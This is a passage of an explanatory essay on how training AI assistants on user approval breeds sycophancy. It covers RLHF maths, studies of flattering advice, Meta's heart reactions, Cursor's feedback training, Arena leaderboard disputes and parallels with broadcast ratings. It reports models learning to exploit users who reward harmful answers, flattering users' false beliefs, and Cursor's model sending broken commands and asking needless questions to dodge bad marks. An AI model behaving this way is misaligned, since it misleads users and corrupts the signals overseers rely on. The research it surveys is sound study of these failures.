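The experiments show that an assistant can learn through ordinary training to identify and exploit a small group of users who reward harmful answers, if such users exist and something in the conversation identifies them. They don't show how often real people reward harmful answers, because the researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would reward. They also don't show how easily an assistant could recognise susceptible people from the notes it keeps on real users. Williams and colleagues think a small minority of such people is plausible, since people may like having their views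 confirmed or may rate an answer before its bad effects appear. They also cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues, which found similar but less dangerous effects when models learned from annotators' judgements.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Sharma and colleagues argued in 2023 that human preference data favours answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when a developer trains a model on such a preference. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

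This training makes high-reward answers more likely while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, it multiplies the starting model's probability of giving each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Agreement becomes more common if, among the starting model's answers, those that agree with the user have a higher multiplier on average than those that don't.

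Take a question in which the user states a false belief. Half of the model's answers agree with it, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction, and the strength of the training is 2. Each agreeing answer then gets e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, times the weight of a correction. The new share of agreeing answers is

(0.5 × 2.72) ÷ (0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.73.

Agreement has risen from 50 to 73 per cent. In the most widely used kind of reward model, a reward gap of 0.5 means that people preferred the agreeing answer in only about 62 per cent of comparisons. Training can therefore make a model more one-sided than the people it learned from. At a strength of 4, the model would agree 88 per cent of the time.

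The effect also depends on how often the model's answers agreed with the false belief before training. If that share had been 1 per cent, the same training would have raised it to only 2.7 per cent.

Average rewards can mislead developers when training is strong. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.3. At a strength of 0.1, training reduces their share from 50 to 48 per cent, as a developer would hope. At a strength of 2, it increases their share to 85 per cent, because the few charming answers receive most of the weight. A developer who checked only the averages, or tested the reward only with weak training, would not expect this increase.

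Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated and scored 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher on average and less common on the others.

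#### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, and making it just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the first example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage of the agreeing answers and keeps their share at 50 per cent. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one stays closest to the result training would otherwise have produced, so it should preserve as much as possible of what the model learns from the reward.

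The penalty doesn't remove existing sycophancy, so a model that agrees half the time before training would still agree half the time afterward. It also requires the developer to detect, during training, when a user's belief is false and the answer supports it. Many answers endorse a belief only through emphasis. Training could exploit the detector's mistakes, just as it exploits flaws in the reward. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty in a full training run, but they cite an earlier study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a system chose the best of several answers.

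#### Does preference data favour agreement?

The evidence is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgements. The more agreeable answer led by 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 10.6 in a collection from Anthropic, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathered judgements in five countries to study differences in values. When a user made a moral claim that the researchers' grading system classified as invalid, the lead grew to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer led by 2.3.

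Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer led by 14.2 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. But a reward model may learn from such examples to score agreement highly in general, even when the user is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens with thumbs-up clicks. Someone with a mistaken belief is likely to favour an answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater might know the belief is wrong.

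### Do people reward answers that mislead them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, on how flattering advice affects people who are in a dispute. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real dispute of their own with an assistant set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

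The table gives the effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Quality of the reply | Trust in its competence | Wish to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
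| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.43 | +0.61 |

People who received sycophantic replies rated them more highly and were less inclined to apologise. Cheng and colleagues found that 50 per cent of the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with 75 per cent of the critical group. A warm tone made no significant difference to people's judgement of the dispute. People trusted the advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

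The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from people's dislike of criticism. Praise may add little once an assistant has stopped criticising, which could explain why Naveed and Fain's participants did not prefer deliberately flattering versions to the ordinary model. In the live chats, nobody knew which side of the dispute was right, so becoming more confident wasn't always a mistake. Participants said they would come back, but Cheng and colleagues did not track whether they did.

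*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher proportion of thumbs-ups than average. When the distortion seemed to have happened, ratings were still above average if it affected the user's picture of reality, but much lower than average if it affected their value judgements or actions.

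This may be because people who act on bad advice often find out it was bad, while people who have accepted a false belief usually don't know it is false. If so, training on these clicks would discourage some kinds of harm and encourage others. But the clicks come from different conversations, and people who are easily misled may also give a thumbs-up more readily.

### What happened in real products

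Meta's experiment with heart reactions is closer to what a developer would do in practice. Han and colleagues compared three versions of the company's assistant in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each version. In training, all three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, while the weight on the heart score was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score |
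|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28 per cent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is uncertain and could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 per cent. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements, so users may not have found the answers 16 per cent less helpful. Safety scores also fell in both versions.

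The answers did not get longer, but they were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and ended with a follow-up question about half as often. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. Han and colleagues found that their heart model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Training for hearts would therefore do little to discourage pleasant falsehoods, and the developer would have to rely on the other scores to catch them.

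Meta chose hearts partly because they were associated with users coming back. If a new user gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the answers on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5 per cent higher. Someone who already likes the assistant will probably both leave hearts and return, so these figures don't show that training for more hearts would make more users return. Han and colleagues warned that tricks such as needless goodbyes might please users for a while but reduce long-term use. They suggested training for hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high, but left this for later work.

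In 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, reported results from training its Composer model on how users responded to the assistant's work. In an A/B test, the new version's edits remained in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. The new version was also 10.3 per cent faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

Users' responses to code are probably a better guide to quality than a heart on a friendly message, because a programmer will usually notice when a program doesn't work and remove the faulty part. Even so, according to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, the model learned to get around this signal by sending broken commands to other software to avoid bad marks, and by asking unnecessary questions to put off making edits.

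### Sycophancy from other parts of training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of openly documented models after each stage of training. They measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with the user's opinions, and flattered people who asked for personal advice. In all nine comparisons, a model trained only to imitate example answers already had a sycophancy score at least 92 per cent as high as its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

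One of the largest increases came later still. The model OLMo 3 became 11.7 points more likely to agree with users' opinions during its final stage of training, which rewarded answers that a computer could check and did not directly involve approval.

These results count against the idea that preference training causes most sycophancy, but they don't show that training on approval is harmless. In all three model families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers used in the earlier stage, so other people's approval may have shaped that stage too. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers had used fixed sets of comparisons. A company that keeps training on new clicks from users could produce a much larger effect.

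Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the stage of training at which sycophancy appears depends on which kind is measured. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions. When they put someone's wrong answer before the question, even models that had only been pretrained moved towards it, and a professor's opinion moved them more than an unreliable person's. When the researchers instead waited for an answer and then objected that it didn't seem right, the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training gave up its answer more often.

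Yang and colleagues found almost the opposite in their own test of pressure, where pretrained models abandoned correct answers more often than the same models did after learning from examples. But the tests were quite different. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with reasons and citations, and judged the models' written replies. The other study used a simple objection that gave a model no new reason to change its mind. That study's results point to all the training after pretraining as the cause, which includes imitating examples as well as learning from preferences.

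An assistant can become more agreeable even when its training scores come from an AI instead of users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, the model's rate of endorsing claims it should have challenged was 2.95 percentage points higher than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had chosen values that were likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

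Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, without any further training. It increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 finished models.

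## Are user votes on assistants skewed or gamed as ratings were?

Thumbs-up clicks are probably a more skewed sample than any major rating service used, because users choose whether to click and very few do. Public rankings based on votes have a different weakness, because a developer can test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score, much as networks left bad nights out of their averages. Arena, the company that runs the best-known ranking, has tightened its rules but still allows this.

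### Who clicks?

Users of most assistants rarely rate an answer. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google programmers and the company's internal coding assistant. The programmers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6 per cent), and did so in only 2 per cent of conversations. Nam and colleagues thought that people had little reason to interrupt their work to rate answers. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, found that users of a research assistant rated fewer than 2 per cent of its reports. Clicks on cited papers predicted whether users would return better than ratings did.

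The rate can be much higher. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a public chatbot trial in which 31 per cent of users rated at least one message and 19 per cent of conversations contained a rating. People trying out a new chatbot may be more interested in judging it than programmers with a job to finish are.

The balance of praise and complaint also varies between products. About three-quarters of the ratings that Claude users gave in October and November 2024 were thumbs-ups, according to *Who's in Charge?*, while users of the public chatbot gave almost as many thumbs-downs as thumbs-ups. Nam and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the messages Google's programmers wrote to the assistant were negative in tone and 1 per cent were positive. A programmer whose code works may go on to the next task without praising the assistant, so this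 doesn't mean that Google's assistant was worse than Claude.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a more extreme case. Only 34 per cent of the feedback clicks on one company's assistant were positive, but an estimated 83 per cent of its answers were satisfactory. Users were up to 28 times as likely to click in some kinds of interaction as in others. These figures come from the researchers' earlier description of their method, so they are weak evidence about assistants in general.

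### Why more clicks don't help

Suppose that people are satisfied with 80 per cent of an assistant's million conversations. They click in 0.5 per cent of the conversations that satisfy them and 5 per cent of those that don't. The developer receives

- 800,000 × 0.005 = 4,000 thumbs-ups;
- 200,000 × 0.05 = 10,000 thumbs-downs.

Approval appears to be 29 per cent. With 14,000 clicks, the standard error is only 0.4 percentage points, so the figure looks precise even though it is 51 points too low. A hundred times as many conversations would shrink the standard error to 0.04 points, but approval would still appear to be 29 per cent. A random sample of 1,200 conversations, with an answer from every user, would give a figure close to 80 per cent, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Most of the homes Nielsen chose agreed to take part, which left much less room for error from non-response.

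Morandi and Viswanathan tried to correct the bias by grouping conversations by topic and weighting each topic by its true share of use. They tested the method on a public collection of answers graded by an AI, with simulated clicks. The raw percentage of positive clicks was 25 to 43 points away from the true figure. The correction reduced the error to 4 to 13 points, but only when the researchers supplied rough estimates of how readily satisfied and dissatisfied people click. Without those estimates, similar methods missed by 22 to 33 points. Click counts alone can't show whether a topic with few thumbs-ups has bad answers or satisfied users who don't bother to click.

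The researchers say a developer can get these estimates from its own feedback. But many thumbs-downs could also mean the answers are bad, so surveying a random sample of users would be safer.

Biased clicks can still be useful for comparing two versions of an assistant. If the same kinds of people click in both halves of an A/B test, both figures may be wrong by a similar amount, and the better version may still score higher. Crossley and Hooper similarly ranked radio programmes almost alike. The comparison fails if the new version changes who clicks, or if it pleases the people who click but is worse for everyone else.

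### Is the feedback good enough for training?

Some researchers have looked for feedback in users' messages, such as "great job" or a complaint about a missing detail. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In conversations from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), many of these users praised the model for ignoring its safety rules. A developer that trained on all praise would reinforce ignoring those rules.

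Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. They used a stronger model to write answers that addressed them, then trained on those answers. This helped on a test of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that complaints are more useful than such results suggest, because AI judges often miss the improvement. They asked two models to revise answers that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem 89 per cent of the time when it saw the complaint and 70 per cent when it didn't. For the smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. Yet when only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one.

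These percentages are uncertain because human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether a real complaint had been resolved. But the complaints also helped in a second experiment, where the researchers had put known errors into the answers and the human checks agreed well with the automatic verdicts.

A thumbs-down contains much less information than a written complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort written complaints and found that only 47.9 per cent should affect the answers given to other people. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A thumbs-down would have marked a good recipe as bad.

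### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, says the site has a large community of model enthusiasts, so its voters are also volunteers with particular interests. About 70 per cent of the votes in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* were the first in a session, which suggests that the ranking depends heavily on first impressions.

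Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model a score and finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. On Arena's scale, the chance that a model beats another whose score is d points lower is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 15-point lead about 52 per cent. Two models can be ranked even if users have never compared them directly, as long as users have compared both with some of the same other models.

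The leading models' scores are often very close. In early September 2026 the first-placed model had 1507 points, the third 1504, the eighth 1494 and the twelfth 1489, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### The best of ten

After 1,200 votes against equally good opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,200), or about 1.4 percentage points. That is about 10 points on Arena's scale. Arena lists models after as few as 1,000 votes, so a new model's score could have a standard error this large.

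Now suppose that a developer privately tests ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 1489 and an error of 10 points. Some will be lucky and others unlucky. The highest of ten normally distributed errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the best result will average

1489 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 1504.

If the developer publishes only that result, the model will appear about 15 points better than it is. In September 2026, that gain would have moved it from twelfth place to a tie with the third-place model. Testing two variants would add about 6 points on average, and testing 27 would add about 20.

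NBC also raised its average by retitling its newscast on bad nights so that those nights didn't count, but the ratings for the remaining nights were still accurate. When a developer tests ten equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score is too high, and the winner's advantage would disappear if new voters judged that variant.

### The dispute over private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Developers didn't have to publish these scores. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

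To see how much this could matter, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

Arena replied that the error ranges of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was no larger than chance would produce. This is correct, but it is also why a developer shouldn't be able to publish only the higher score.

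The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the advantage. In one part of their paper, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten simulated variants, and in another, about 50 points from twenty. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated that a developer would gain about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink as new votes came in. The calculation above gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's estimate is plausible. In September 2026, even 11 points would have lifted the twelfth-placed model above the eighth.

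Arena also argued that private tests help developers find their best models. If the variants really differ, new votes should confirm the winner's lead. But the developer is then choosing the variant voters like most, which may not be the most accurate.

Developers can also use Arena's data for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. In their experiment, raising the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how many more human votes the model would win.

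#### Meta's Llama 4 entry

In April 2025 Meta caused a separate dispute by entering an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking that differed from the public release. Willison (2025) quotes the ranking's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and added the public version to the site.

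Meta's entry was more like hyping than like retitling a newscast. People who voted for the experimental Maverick presumably did prefer its answers, just as special films shown during sweeps drew a real audience. But anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of those votes got a different model.

### What Arena changed

Arena's policy as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limits the ranking to models that the public can use. A developer that releases a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the final version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs.

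Since September 2025 Arena has marked scores from private tests as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. This warns readers about the best-of-ten problem but may not remove it. If Arena combines 1,200 private votes that made a model look 15 points too good with 2,000 new ones, the remaining error is about

15 × 1,200 ÷ 3,200 ≈ 6 points.

Using only the new votes would remove the error entirely.

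Singh and colleagues' most important recommendation was that Arena permanently publish every private score. They also suggested limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither recommendation. It still lets developers test several variants, subject to its capacity, and gives them the results privately.

Researchers have also shown that coordinated voting could move a model up or down the ranking, which would be closer to rigging. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several defences. In July 2025 the company strengthened its filters for repeated prompts, which removed about 10 per cent of votes. It also strengthened its filters for conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its identity, which accounted for less than 4 per cent. In September it began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

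Some votes were skewed without any cheating. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between models. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been using. It adjusted the scores for both biases.

Arena now publishes the best and worst rank that each model could plausibly have, alongside its single rank. This is similar to the 1963 proposal to publish broadcast ratings as ranges. The company has also added measures that don't depend on votes alone. In June 2026 it started a ranking of AI agents based partly on whether users downloaded the results or had to try again. In October it added an index of failures that a voter might easily miss, such as acting without permission or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

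Like the rating services, Arena earns money from companies whose products it measures, selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Its revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026, and investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena has published its ranking software and releases some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of its work, but not how many private variants a developer tested before choosing one.

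### Do voters reward presentation?

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or looks better organised. In August 2024 the ranking's operators tried to separate this effect from the quality of the content. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, added each answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists to the Bradley–Terry calculation. The calculation could then attribute part of a win to these features rather than to the model.

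They measured the difference in length between two answers as a fraction of their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) is therefore only 0.02 (20 ÷ 1,020) when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 (20 ÷ 60) when they have 40 and 20.

After the adjustment, the smaller models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

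This is good evidence that votes partly track presentation, but Li and colleagues acknowledged that the adjustment could be unfair to some models. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the calculation can't fully separate length from quality. Showing voters the same content at different lengths and in different formats would be a better test, and the researchers said they hoped to run randomised trials. The four features also don't include tone, so the adjustment wouldn't reduce any advantage a short, plain answer gained by flattering the user.

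## Where does the comparison with broadcasting break down?

A broadcaster had to please millions of people with the same programme, while an assistant can give each user a different answer that nobody else sees. This is probably the most important difference between ratings and approval signals, because it makes flattery easier to produce and harder to detect. Some other differences favour assistants. For instance, a developer can train for accuracy as well as approval, and withdraw a bad update within days.

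### Exposure and approval

A broadcast rating measures exposure to a program, while a thumbs-up records that somebody liked the answer. A thumbs-down records a complaint, which a television viewer could register only by changing the channel or switching off. A developer therefore learns more about what people think from each click than a network learns from a metered home.

Flattery also wins a thumbs-up more easily than it raises a broadcast rating. An answer only has to please the user at the moment of clicking, but a programme has to get people to tune in and keep them there, and telling them how clever they are won't do that for long.

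Ratings and user approval can also reward opposite things. A report on contaminated food may keep viewers watching by frightening them, which raises its rating even if they feel worse afterwards. An assistant that frightened its users would probably lose approval. The history of sensational news is therefore a poor guide to how training on approval changes answers, which are more likely to become soothing than alarming. But OpenAI also looks at usage patterns in its A/B tests, and these are closer to ratings, so both kinds of measure may shape an assistant.

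### The same programme for everyone

Suppose half the public holds a political opinion and the other half rejects it. If a programme endorses the opinion, its audience grows by a tenth among those who agree and shrinks by a tenth among those who don't, so the broadcaster gains nothing. An assistant answers each user separately, so it can agree with everybody and gain a tenth in both halves. The need for a mass audience therefore limited how far broadcasters could flatter people's beliefs, although a channel aimed at one side partly escapes this limit.

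Personal answers also have an advantage, because an assistant can help someone with an unusual interest without taking anything away from other users. In Steiner's model, by contrast, competing stations might all show the most popular type of programme.

Outsiders can't see what an assistant tells most people, whereas anyone could watch a broadcast. Newton Minow could invite station owners to watch their own stations for a day, and researchers could tape newscasts and grade them. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered so many people that users soon noticed and complained. If it had flattered only a susceptible few, as the models in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to do, most users would have had nothing to complain about. Only the developer has everyone's conversations, so a critic who suspects a problem has to ask the developer for the evidence.

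### Who can overrule the number?

Television executives could read the ratings and still keep a programme that few people watched, as the Firestone company did for years because it liked the music. Managers at an AI developer have the same freedom when they decide whether to launch a new version, but they have much less control during training, when nobody reviews each of the thousands of steps.

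A network can put more murders in its late newscast without changing its cartoons. But an assistant usually answers every kind of question with the same model, so a habit it learns in one kind of conversation may appear in another. Users of Meta's assistant left hearts mostly in casual conversations, yet training on those hearts changed the model that also handled everything else.

A developer can choose to reward other things besides user approval, although OpenAI admits that choosing the right set of signals is difficult and that each has its quirks. A network that wanted more careful news had to persuade its reporters, editors and station managers, whereas a developer can increase the weight on accuracy and train the model again. Retraining helps only if someone has noticed the problem and can measure it.

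### Who needs the figure to be right?

Advertisers paid by the rating point, so they lost money when a rating was too high, and broadcasters lost money when it was too low. Both therefore had a reason to support outside audits. No one buys or sells thumbs-up data in this way. If a developer's approval figures are badly skewed, no customer receives a wrong bill, and no equivalent of the Media Rating Council audits them.

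The lack of a buyer also removes the main reason to cheat. A radio station gave away cars during a survey because it could sell the inflated rating to someone else, while a developer that inflated its own private figures would only mislead itself. A team that wants its update released may still be slow to question a good result. Developers do have a reason to cheat on public rankings such as Arena's, because a high place there helps to sell a model.

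ChatGPT now has outside buyers, its advertisers, but they want to know about advertisements. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more measurement tools and partnerships with companies that estimate which advertisements led to sales. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that advertisers can't see the queries OpenAI's system writes to match their advertisements to conversations, and that OpenAI has no plans to report results for individual prompts. An advertiser has good reason to ask whether a click came from a real customer, but less reason to ask whether the answer above its advertisement was true, unless the answer was embarrassing enough to harm the brand.

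### Who pays for assistants?

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and launched them in the United States the next month. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) limited them to free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan at $8 a month in the United States. By 21 October, advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had bought them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

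ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly, but it is still small beside OpenAI's other income. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives a rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, which may have been a holiday peak. OpenAI projected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so even at the holiday rate, advertising would supply less than a tenth of its income. That rate also works out to only about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, while a Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year.

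Commercial radio and television in the United States depended far more on advertisers than chat assistants do. No single company among 100,000 is likely to have the influence over ChatGPT that Revlon had over its quiz shows. But subscriptions don't remove the pressure to please people, because a company can lose paying customers by making an assistant less agreeable. Users reminded OpenAI of this in August 2025, when they made it bring back GPT-4o.

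Google seems to be moving the same way. In January it said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, as Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports. By December it was preparing to analyse users' conversations for opportunities to show them ads, according to a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation described in Dosi's *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (2026). Google had not set a launch date.

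#### Promises about time and influence

OpenAI says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." If it keeps this promise, it is giving up a goal close to the one broadcasters pursued under ratings. But the promise doesn't cover how often people come back. A few months earlier OpenAI had been aiming for more daily users, which a company can do without trying to lengthen conversations. OpenAI also didn't explain how an outsider could check that it was keeping the promise.

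OpenAI's other advertising rules have already changed. In January it said advertisements could not appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. According to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), by August it was accepting some health and finance advertisements and had changed its rules four times since March. This doesn't necessarily contradict the January rule, because an advertisement for a health product need not appear beside a conversation about illness, but it shows that the rules can change within months.

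In April OpenAI began selling advertisements by the click. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* points out that this ties revenue to what users do rather than to passive exposure. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question about running shoes may bring in more from these advertisements than someone who talks to it about loneliness for three hours and never clicks. OpenAI would then be tempted to steer people towards shopping more than to keep them talking.

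John Battelle, a writer on the technology industry, expects OpenAI to give in to that temptation. In *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* (2026), he argues that the company will have to change its products if its advertisements perform worse than its competitors'. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust the answers of a model trained to earn advertising revenue. These are predictions and worries, and OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the company chooses advertisements separately from the system that writes replies. This makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular answer, but it wouldn't prevent OpenAI from training its next model to encourage the kinds of conversation in which people click on advertisements.

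### Social media as a case in between

Battelle and NYU Stern compare assistants with social media rather than with broadcasting. Their comparison is closer in some ways, because a ranking algorithm chooses different posts for each user. But the algorithm can only choose among posts that people have written, while an assistant writes its own answers.

In April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how this kind of ranking affected what people saw. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers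 also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets however a company ranks them. Comparing the algorithm's tweets with the latest tweets for the same person separates the algorithm's effect from the effect of whom that person follows. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the latest ones in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers ordinarily varied.

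| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see similar tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a tweet chosen by the algorithm was angrier than one of the latest tweets about 63 times in 100. A difference of 0.06 would mean that readers preferred the algorithm's tweet about 52 times in 100, barely better than chance. The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

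Twitter's own randomised tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the newest tweets first. A manager who looked only at time spent would have called the ranking a success, although users said they valued the political tweets it chose less. This is good evidence for Minow's complaint that an audience figure doesn't show what people would rather have seen.

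A thumbs-up, however, is more like the participants' answers about which tweets they wanted. Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by those answers, choosing the ten each person wanted most from the same pool of about twenty. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they wanted reduced the outrage but might have left them with more tweets they agreed with, a risk much like sycophancy in an assistant.

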